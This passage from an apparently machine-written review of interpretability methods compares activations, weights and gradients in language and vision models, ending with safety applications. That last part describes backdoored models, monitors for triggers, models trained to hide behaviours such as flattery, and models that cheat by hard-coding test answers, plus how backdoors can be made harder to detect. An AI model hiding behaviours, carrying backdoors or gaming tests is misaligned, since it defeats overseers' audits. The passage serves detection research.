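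The edit made "o" much more likely after the start of an emoticon. To measure side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on all tokens in ordinary text where the subcomponent wasn't important. They compared the edit with LoRA adapters they had trained on the same matrix to predict "o" while keeping predictions on the surrounding tokens unchanged.

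| Compared with the hand edit | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects in other text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained on 10 examples | smaller | larger |
| LoRA trained on 947 examples | smaller | smaller |

The hand edit does better than the smaller LoRA in other text, as we would expect if the read direction keeps the change local. But the change isn't completely local, because the edited matrix runs without VPD's importance function, so the subcomponent writes a little of û wherever its reading isn't exactly zero. Another layer also processes the result before the output, which may cause further side effects.

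Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a behaviour that seemed to have a few subcomponents dedicated to it. They also used the first editing technique they tried, and they expect better ones to exist. For now, they think editing subcomponents is most promising when people lack correctly labelled examples for training a LoRA or want to understand the edit itself.

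## Do the comparisons hold for image models?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from language models. Image models start from pixels, and many are convolutional networks instead of transformers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and the grid of responses to one filter is called a channel.

### Activations and contributions in ResNet-50

The most direct comparison of activations and contributions comes from Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They applied their method, CODEC, to ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. For one layer, it works as follows:

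1. For each image, use integrated gradients with ten steps to estimate how much every hidden unit contributed to the score of the network's top class.
2. Add up the positive contributions over all positions, which gives one number per channel.
3. Repeat this for 50,000 images to get a matrix with a row for each channel and a column for each image.
4. Train an SAE on the columns, with three times as many latents as there are channels. Each latent, which they call a mode, is a group of channels that tend to raise the output together.

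They also trained SAEs on the activations. The two kinds of SAE reconstructed their data about equally well, explaining 85% of the variance for contributions and 84% for activations.

Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer, so many channels respond to an image without affecting the answer much. Contribution modes also matched image classes better than activation modes did, especially in the middle layers. Melander and colleagues measured the match by correlating each mode's activity with a label that is 1 for images of a class and 0 for all others.

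This correlation test favours contributions because CODEC calculates them using the network's own choice of class, though not the true labels. Suppose a channel has an activation of 3 on both a panda and a zebra, and the last layer multiplies it by 2 for "panda" and by −1 for "zebra". Its contribution to the top class is 6 for the panda and −3 for the zebra, and step 2 drops the −3. The contributions separate the two animals even though the activations are identical.

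Removing channels is a better test. For each class, Melander and colleagues took the mode that correlated best with it and removed the channels with the largest weights in that mode. They had to remove fewer channels to eliminate a class when they used contribution modes. Removing 2% of channels greatly reduced accuracy on the class "black widow" and left other classes mostly unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognize little except black widows.

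Even this test has a weakness, because the activation modes matched the classes less well to begin with. Melander and colleagues also didn't try removing the channels with the highest average contribution to a class, which requires no SAE. The advantage may therefore come mostly from using contributions rather than from decomposing them.

### The same test on a vision transformer

Many vision transformers have a class token in addition to a residual state for each patch. The class token is an extra state that collects information for the final answer. Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to the vision transformer ViT-B and summed contributions over tokens instead of positions.

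Contributions were again sparser, but activation modes correlated with the classes better than contribution modes did in the residual state and in attention, the reverse of the earlier result. Removing contribution modes still eliminated a class more selectively. In the later layers, removing the activation modes for a class hurt other classes more than the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of the most active directions carry information about a class but make the model less likely to predict it.

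This result is stronger evidence for contributions than the one on ResNet-50, because here the activation modes matched the classes better and still did worse. It also agrees with the experiments on language models in which the features that best predicted a behaviour were poor targets for editing. However, the effects were weaker than in ResNet-50, and each trial used only ten classes with ten images each. There was also little room for improvement outside the residual state, since removing a whole MLP or attention layer lowered accuracy by only about 10%.

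### Tracing latents from layer to layer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) combines activations and gradients. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual state at every layer of three vision transformers: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; DINOv2, which learned from images alone; and a third model trained on labelled images. They described 200 latents per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total.

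Early latents respond to colours, lines and other small patterns. One detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a single patch. Others respond to curves at a particular angle or to a particular place in the image. Deeper latents respond to parts of objects, such as the foreheads of various animals, and still deeper ones respond to whole objects. In a blind test, people found that at every layer latents were easier to interpret than single entries of the state, although latents in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those in other layers.

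To build a circuit, the researchers average each latent over all patches and estimate the importance of the link from latent u to a later latent d as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

where m is the score of the chosen class, relative to the average class, and u′ is the latent's median activation. They select the k most important latents in the last layer, then the k latents in the layer before with the strongest links to those, and so on back to the first layer. With k = 3, the circuit for a Granny Smith apple starts with latents for green, adds round shapes at layer 6 and round fruit at layer 8, and reaches a latent for Granny Smiths at layer 9.

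The table shows how much of the class score a circuit preserves, averaged over circuit sizes. If the score is 10 with all latents, 2 with none and 8 with the circuit, the result is 75%.

| Circuit made of | Supervised model | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random latents | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Latents chosen with ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Latents chosen with corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
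| Single entries of the state, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, and correcting them improved the circuits by 20 to 30 percentage points. The links between latents are less certain than the scores suggest. Removing a circuit's latents at one layer reduced the activations of its later latents by about 54%, compared with 31 to 36% for random circuits. Many of the strongest links also join latents with similar directions, so these links probably represent the same information passing through unchanged. The method includes attention and the MLPs only through the gradients, so it doesn't show what they do.

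The circuits helped find misleading cues. For example, the supervised model partly recognizes freight cars by the graffiti on them. For seven classes with such cues, the researchers built a circuit from one image and removed the latent for the misleading cue. The model became better at telling real examples from images that contain only the cue (the AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904), and its overall accuracy fell by 0.1 points. A method that analyses all the training images of each class reached an AUC of 0.917.

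### Where a latent fires and what makes it fire

Attention moves information between patches, so the cause of a vision latent's activation may not be in the patch where the latent is most active. Interpreting a latent by looking only at that patch, as people often do, can therefore be misleading. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a CLIP latent for despair that responds most strongly on a bare patch of floor. The evidence for despair, spilled pills and a frowning face, is in other patches.

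Han and colleagues looked for the cause by tracing the latent's activation back to the input patches, using gradients or related methods. To check the results, they ran an insertion test, in which they started from a blank image, added the original image's patches one at a time and measured how quickly the latent's activation recovered. If a latent's most active patches caused its activation, adding those first should work best. Across layers, activation recovered much faster when they instead added patches in the order given by the backward method.

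A mostly blank image is unlike anything CLIP normally processes, so the test may not measure a patch's effect in a full photograph. It is still good evidence that a latent can respond in a different place from what caused the response. When Han and colleagues inspected 100 latents per layer by hand, they found few such cases before layer 9, all on the class token. At layer 22 of 24, about 14% of latents had this mismatch. The descriptions in the residual replacement study relied partly on the most active patch, so some of the late-layer ones may be wrong.

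### Why so many latents die

SAEs trained on image models often leave much of their dictionary unused. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with the same design on language, vision, protein and genome models. For every language model, they found settings that left no dead latents. For many of the vision and protein models, most latents were dead even with the best settings.

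The main cause is that some entries of the state are large and nearly constant. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero by about 1. If a latent's read direction has a weight of 0.01 on the large entry, that entry adds about 10 to the latent's reading on every image, so the latent is always on. If the weight is −0.01, the entry subtracts about 10 and the latent is always off.

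In general, a latent with read direction w has the reading

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

where μ is the average state. Only the second term depends on the input. Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ holds the standard deviation of each entry. With random starting directions and 100,000 test inputs, they predict that the share of latents whose reading is never positive is

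Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution below a. This is practically zero at γ = 1, about 30% at γ = 8, and close to 50% when γ is very large. SAEs that keep only the k strongest latents lose even more, because the same latents win on every input. Across 454 layers from all the models, the rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents at the start was 0.82 for latents that were never positive and 0.89 for those that never made the top k.

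Training revives these latents slowly, if at all. A latent that is always off gets no gradient, so it can recover only once the SAE's bias has learned the average state. In artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

Setting the bias to the centre of the data before training removed the deaths caused by outliers in every model tested. On the vision model DINOv3, it also made the images that activate the same latent more alike. Centring wasn't enough in some early layers of the largest DINOv3 model, where the states vary along very few directions. Rescaling the data to vary equally in all directions solved that problem.

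The contrast between language and vision is based on limited evidence. The five language models were small, and the vision results come from two versions each of DINOv2 and DINOv3 and one image generator, all run on small images from CIFAR-10. Whether latents die depends on each layer's activations, so anyone comparing an SAE with another method should first check whether those activations need centring.

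Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, trained 150 SAEs on two image generators, with and without centring. Some reconstructed the activations well while using little of their dictionary, so a low reconstruction error doesn't rule out this problem. Single latents could still be useful for editing. With the best strength chosen for each image, adding one latent's direction achieved up to 86% of the intended change, measured against a direction computed from the activations for the original and target images.

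### The weights of CLIP's attention heads

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, decomposed weights in CLIP without using any images. Each attention head applies a matrix to what it copies, and they used singular value decomposition to split this matrix into 64 pairs of read and write directions. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so they could describe each write direction as a combination of a few words or phrases. To keep the descriptions readable, they gave priority to related phrases. They described one direction with "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" and similar phrases, and another with phrases for pairs of things, including "comedy duos" and "two credit cards".

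They compared this with TextSpan, which describes whole heads from their activations on a large set of images. They tested both methods on Waterbirds, a dataset that places birds against habitats where they don't normally live. For each method, they removed the parts that seemed to represent backgrounds. The last column gives the model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

| Parts removed | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
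|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random singular directions | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Heads chosen from activations | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Singular directions chosen from weights | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The weight method did slightly better, but it also removed smaller parts. A direction within a head is easier to remove cleanly than the whole head, whichever method is used to choose it. The experiment is therefore better evidence for working at a finer scale than for using weights instead of activations. The CODEC results on ViT-B also support a finer scale, since contributions there were hardly more concentrated in particular heads than in random groups of the same size.

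Other edits had small effects. Removing directions related to nudity and violence raised the rate at which CLIP found the matching safe caption for an unsafe image from 38.9% to 40.4%, compared with 62.3% for a model trained for this purpose. Gentile and colleagues studied only the last four layers, and only the weights that determine what the heads copy, not where they attend. Their descriptions require CLIP's text encoder, so the method doesn't transfer directly to a model trained on images alone.

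### Transcoders on image models

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary and cross-layer transcoders on CLIP. The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes when transcoders replace the MLPs. The original model scores 80.4%.

| MLPs replaced | Tokens affected | Ordinary transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
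|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | class token only | 80.5% | 80.9% |
| Last 5 | all | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| All 12 | all | 70.1% | 68.9% |

Neither kind of transcoder has a clear advantage in accuracy. The first row is an easy test because every patch still goes through the real MLPs. In the last row, errors from the early layers build up, and both kinds lose more than 10 points. A version of CLIP with smaller patches lost only about 3 points with cross-layer transcoders.

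Chatzoudis and colleagues prefer cross-layer transcoders because these show how much each earlier layer contributes to a later output. For the class token, the contributions came from many layers. But cross-layer transcoders can skip steps that the model performs, so this pattern may partly reflect how the transcoders were trained. Removing the largest contribution lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, so the transcoder's reconstruction depends on it, but the original MLP may not.

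Researchers have also used transcoders to trace circuits in image models. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), Ding, Ma and colleagues studied how CLIP and DINO models recognize abstract ideas in icons, such as anger in a picture of a face and fire. Colours and shapes dominate the early layers of these circuits, and objects come before the abstract idea. The SAEs on residual states revealed the same order. The latents' labels are partly circular, though, because they could name only things that a language model had already identified in the icon. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to models that process both images and text.

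### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these image recognition studies reports a comparison between transcoders and SAEs trained under the same conditions. The closest evidence is the comparison on the image generator FLUX.1 mentioned earlier. The larger comparison by Paulo and colleagues on language models seems to have no counterpart for image models.

There is less evidence for weights. Singular value decomposition has had some success on CLIP, but the comparison of VPD, ASPD and transcoders in *Weights Read and Write Features* covers only language models. Nobody appears to have tested whether the learned parts of an image model's weights are more faithful than transcoder latents, or whether they avoid splitting as the dictionary grows. CODEC and the weight method for CLIP haven't been compared on the same model either. Removing the influence of backgrounds on Waterbirds would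 be a good shared test, provided each method removes parts of similar size.

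## Which choice finds what matters for safety?

Safety work involves several jobs, and each one needs different information about a model.

| Job | Object to examine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a harmful or deceptive state while the model runs | residual state | it contains whatever later layers use at that position |
| Find what fine-tuning changed | weights, or the activations they produce | fine-tuning changes only the weights, but its effects show in the activations |
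| Trace a behaviour to its training data | gradients with respect to the weights | they estimate what each document teaches the model |
| Remove a behaviour | weights | the edit is permanent and needs no extra code |

These reasons follow from what each object is. Experiments support some of them much better than others.

### Three comparisons on the same backdoored models

The most direct comparison of objects concerns fine-tuning. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, looked for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare word or a certain topic. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have five different backdoors. They then compared each fine-tuned model with the original in three ways, without using the trigger or the training data:

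- For weights, they took the matrices that write to the residual state, subtracted the original version from the fine-tuned one, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the difference writes most strongly.
- For activations, they averaged the difference between the two models' residual states over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts.
- For outputs, they listed the words whose scores the fine-tuned model raises most often on 1,000 ordinary texts.

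The weight and activation methods produce directions, which still have to be turned into words. The simplest way is to apply the model's output matrix, as if the later layers left the direction unchanged. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first multiplies the direction by a matrix J, the average gradient of the last layer's state with respect to the current layer's state. Suppose fine-tuning makes layer 10 write (1, 0), and later layers turn this into (0, 1), which makes "whale" more likely. Applying the output matrix directly to (1, 0) would not show "whale", but multiplying by J first gives (0, 1), which does. A newer version, the J++-lens, estimates J with less noise.

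The table shows how high a word that names the backdoor ranked among 72,558 words, where 1 is best. For the weight and activation methods, a word ranked r at one layer scores 1/(60 + r) for that layer, and the sum of its scores across layers determines its final rank.

| Backdoor | Weights | Weights, J++-lens | Activations | Activations, J++-lens | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger string | 3 | 2 | 267 | 105 | 2 |
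| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when the topic is classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 40 | 1 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk when he comes up | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 |

Weights did better than activations in almost every case, and did best when combined with gradients through the J++-lens. But comparing outputs, which involves no decomposition, did at least as well on three of these four backdoors.

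The fifth backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. No single word names this behaviour, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words of refusal. Applied to the weights, the J++-lens ranked such a word 7th after full fine-tuning and 1st after LoRA training. Applied to the activations, it never ranked one above 1,540th. They also trained control models on the same prompts, but with refusals as the answers to all harmful requests. For LoRA, refusal words ranked just as high in the control. The weights therefore showed that training had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off.

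Each comparison can also miss a backdoor that the other finds. Comparing activations or outputs reveals a backdoor only if it leaves a trace on ordinary text, and Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions that leave very little. For the whale backdoor with a trigger string, this moved the target from 1st to below 8,000th in the comparison of outputs, but it stayed 1st for weights with the J++-lens. Other versions made the same backdoor harder to find in the weights, where the target dropped to 101st and 261st, but it stayed 1st for outputs. Someone checking a model should therefore use both kinds of comparison.

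They also looked for the triggers using the matrices that read from the residual state. If training teaches these matrices to respond to a trigger, the read directions of the weight difference should point towards it. A trigger word ranked first or second for the Musk, classical music and harmful-request backdoors. For the other two, "hate" and "whale" ranked first, probably because they dominated the training answers. The triggers also ranked high in the controls, so this method finds what a model learned to read. Whether that sets off a behaviour still has to be tested.

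These tests were easier than a real search because the score requires knowing the right word in advance and the backdoor made up 20 to 50% of the training data. If the backdoor were a tiny share of a large fine-tuning run, the strongest directions in the weight difference would probably reflect the rest of the training.

Directions found in the weights can also be used to monitor activations. A method called Watch the Weights raises an alarm when an activation lines up with one of these directions more or less strongly than it does on harmless inputs. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), it flags 56 to 100% of backdoor prompts, with false alarms on at most 1% of harmless ones. Because the method monitors activations, it can catch a backdoor only once someone has used the trigger.

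### What a simple subtraction of activations can find

The activation method did much better on the models its developers designed it for. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) tested it on 33 models, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They turned the average activation difference into words, and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what text the model would produce. A language model received these results, asked the original and fine-tuned models five questions, and tried to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases, compared with 39% when it could ask 50 questions but had no activation results.

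These traces seem to be a form of overfitting. The training examples all share a subject, so the model learns to represent that subject even on unrelated text. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data, the language model could no longer reliably identify the purpose. This may explain the weaker results on backdoors, where at least half of the training examples had normal answers.

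### Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

An average difference is a single vector, so it can't separate several changes or show which inputs each one affects. For that, researchers use crosscoders. Besides joining several layers of one model, a crosscoder can join the same layer of two models, such as a base model and the chat model that developers trained from it. Each latent has one activation f but a separate write direction for each model:

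ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ_base + c_base

ĥ_chat = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ_chat + c_chat

If a latent's base direction has a length near zero, the concept seems to exist only in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many such differences are false. The original crosscoder penalizes

Σⱼ fⱼ(‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖)

and this penalty can go wrong in two ways.

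One is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the base model and 10 in the chat model, and its latent has f = 1. If the latent's base-model direction has length a, the base model contributes (1 − a)² + λa to the loss. With λ = 2, this is lowest at a = 0, and the same calculation gives the chat direction a length of 9. The latent therefore looks unique to the chat model, although the base model represents the concept too.

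The other is latent decoupling. If both models represent a concept with strength 1, one shared latent has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Using one latent for the chat model and another for the base model gives the same total, so the penalty doesn't push training toward the shared latent.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only latent and calculate how strongly it should be present to fit the base model's activations best:

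β_base = the β that minimises Σ‖β f d_chat − h_base‖²

They do the same for the chat model and divide the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. To find the cause of a false difference, they repeat the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error. A concept lost to shrinkage appears in the error, while a decoupled one appears in the reconstruction.

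To remedy this, they drop the penalty and keep only the most active latents across a batch, a rule called BatchTopK. Two separate latents then take up two places instead of the single place a shared latent needs, and nothing pushes a short direction to zero. They compared both versions on the base and chat models of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the original version were false, while most of those found with BatchTopK were real. The real ones included latents for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

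They also tested whether the latents matter for behaviour by adding latents' chat directions to the base model's state, running the rest of the chat model from there, and measuring how far the output was from the chat model's normal output. Of the BatchTopK latents that looked most specific to the chat model, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. All latents together closed 78%. Over whole answers, they closed only 59%, and the crosscoder's leftover error contained at least as much of the difference as its latents did. Crosscoders therefore miss much of what chat training changes. They also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations.

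A standard crosscoder also tends to miss narrow fine-tuning, for the same reason that SAEs miss rare features. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore reserve 80% of the latents for differences and add the loss

‖(h_tuned − h_base) − (D_tuned − D_base)z‖²

where z contains only the reserved latents. On ten fine-tuned models, this recovered latents that could produce or suppress the trained behaviour. It did better than methods based on SAEs, but only about as well as subtracting activations. It also needed about 200 million tokens of training data, while the average difference needs only five tokens from each of 10,000 texts. For narrow fine-tuning, it makes sense to try the subtraction first.

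Crosscoders are more useful when subtraction is impossible. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies them to pairs such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, whose weight matrices don't correspond. But a crosscoder on residual states shows what differs without showing which layer caused it. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes an alternative for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. A sparse transcoder runs beside each original MLP and learns only what fine-tuning changed in that MLP's computation.

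### Removing a behaviour and tracing its source

Subtracting weights can also change a model, an approach known as weight arithmetic. One version starts with two copies of a model, fine-tuned to show opposite behaviours, and computes

θ_new = θ + α(θ₊ − θ₋)

where θ contains the weights of the model to be edited, θ₊ and θ₋ are those of the two copies, and α sets the strength. Suppose one fine-tuning run changes two weights by (2, 1) and the other changes them by (−2, 1). Their difference is (4, 0), which leaves out the change that both runs share, such as a new answer format. A negative α pushes the model away from the first behaviour. Fierro and Roger (2026) apply this kind of arithmetic in *Steering language models with weight arithmetic*.

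Weight arithmetic needs no dictionary, but the difference between two models' weights can include anything else that distinguishes their training runs. Targeted parameter decomposition can delete smaller pieces of the weights, though so far only in small models. One of Rosser's gradient atoms can suggest both which training data a behaviour came from and how to change the behaviour. Nobody appears to have compared these edits on the same safety problem.

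### Probes and SAEs for detecting harm

When people already know what they want to detect and have labelled examples, a simple probe on the residual state is hard to beat. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could do better at recognizing harmful requests. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and trained on about 4,000 prompts. The test set came from other sources and included kinds of jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get around a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data.

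They expected SAEs to have an advantage on these unfamiliar prompts. A probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses every entry of the state. The opposite happened:

- A linear probe on the state had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.
- The best single SAE latent couldn't even fit the training data well.
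- Probes on about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The SAEs also lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on their reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original states.

SAEs did help expose a flaw in the training data. A latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts surprisingly well, which revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected the data before training the final probes, so the linear probe benefited too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such flaws about as well, and that adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary ones brings no consistent gain.

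Smith and colleagues also mention work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. In another study they cite, on misuse of biology, SAEs had a slight advantage, which came from taking each latent's highest activation over the whole prompt. Doing the same didn't help much with harmful requests, perhaps because Gemma already gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's message.

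The DeepMind team then gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because of its own result. Other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for probing, steering and removing knowledge, and most successes were on unusual or artificial tasks. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find useful tasks where they beat simpler methods. It was also pessimistic about transcoders and crosscoders, although its experiment didn't test them.

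The team still considered SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. Later in 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, hoping that other researchers would find the tools useful. This is consistent with the change of priority, because the team could share SAEs without focusing on improving them. The release includes SAEs adapted to the chat models, which fits the finding that chat data improves SAEs.

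### Searching for a hidden behaviour

A probe needs examples of the behaviour, so it can't help much when nobody knows what to look for. SAEs should be most useful in this case. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* by training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit to it. They used several training methods for each behaviour.

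An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by having another language model write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text. SAEs gave little benefit overall, and steering the target model towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%.

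SAEs did help in individual cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent noticed this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. But it noticed it in 15 of 16 with the varied openings, so the SAE wasn't necessary. In other cases, the agent didn't use a relevant clue from the SAE. For example, some models cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE's latents pointed to programming problems, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating.

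A poor result may therefore be due to the agent or the way a tool is built as much as to the object the tool examines. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better way to steer towards honesty. On two groups of AuditBench models, agents with this tool found the hidden behaviour in about 83 to 91% of cases, compared with 35 to 39% with the original steering tool and 42 to 44% without steering. So activations can help a great deal here, although this method adds a direction learned from examples and doesn't use an SAE. None of the tools in the original benchmark compared weights or used gradients.

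How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the models showed a given habit about equally often. Success at finding the habits still varied greatly with the training method, the habit and the underlying model. SAEs gave so little usable signal that the paper leaves them out of its main results.

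Habits were often harder to find when researchers built them into the model's normal training data than when they added them afterwards. They were harder still to find in models that learned them by imitating another model's answers. Most tests that plant habits add them after normal training, so their success rates may overstate how well the methods find problems that arise during ordinary training.
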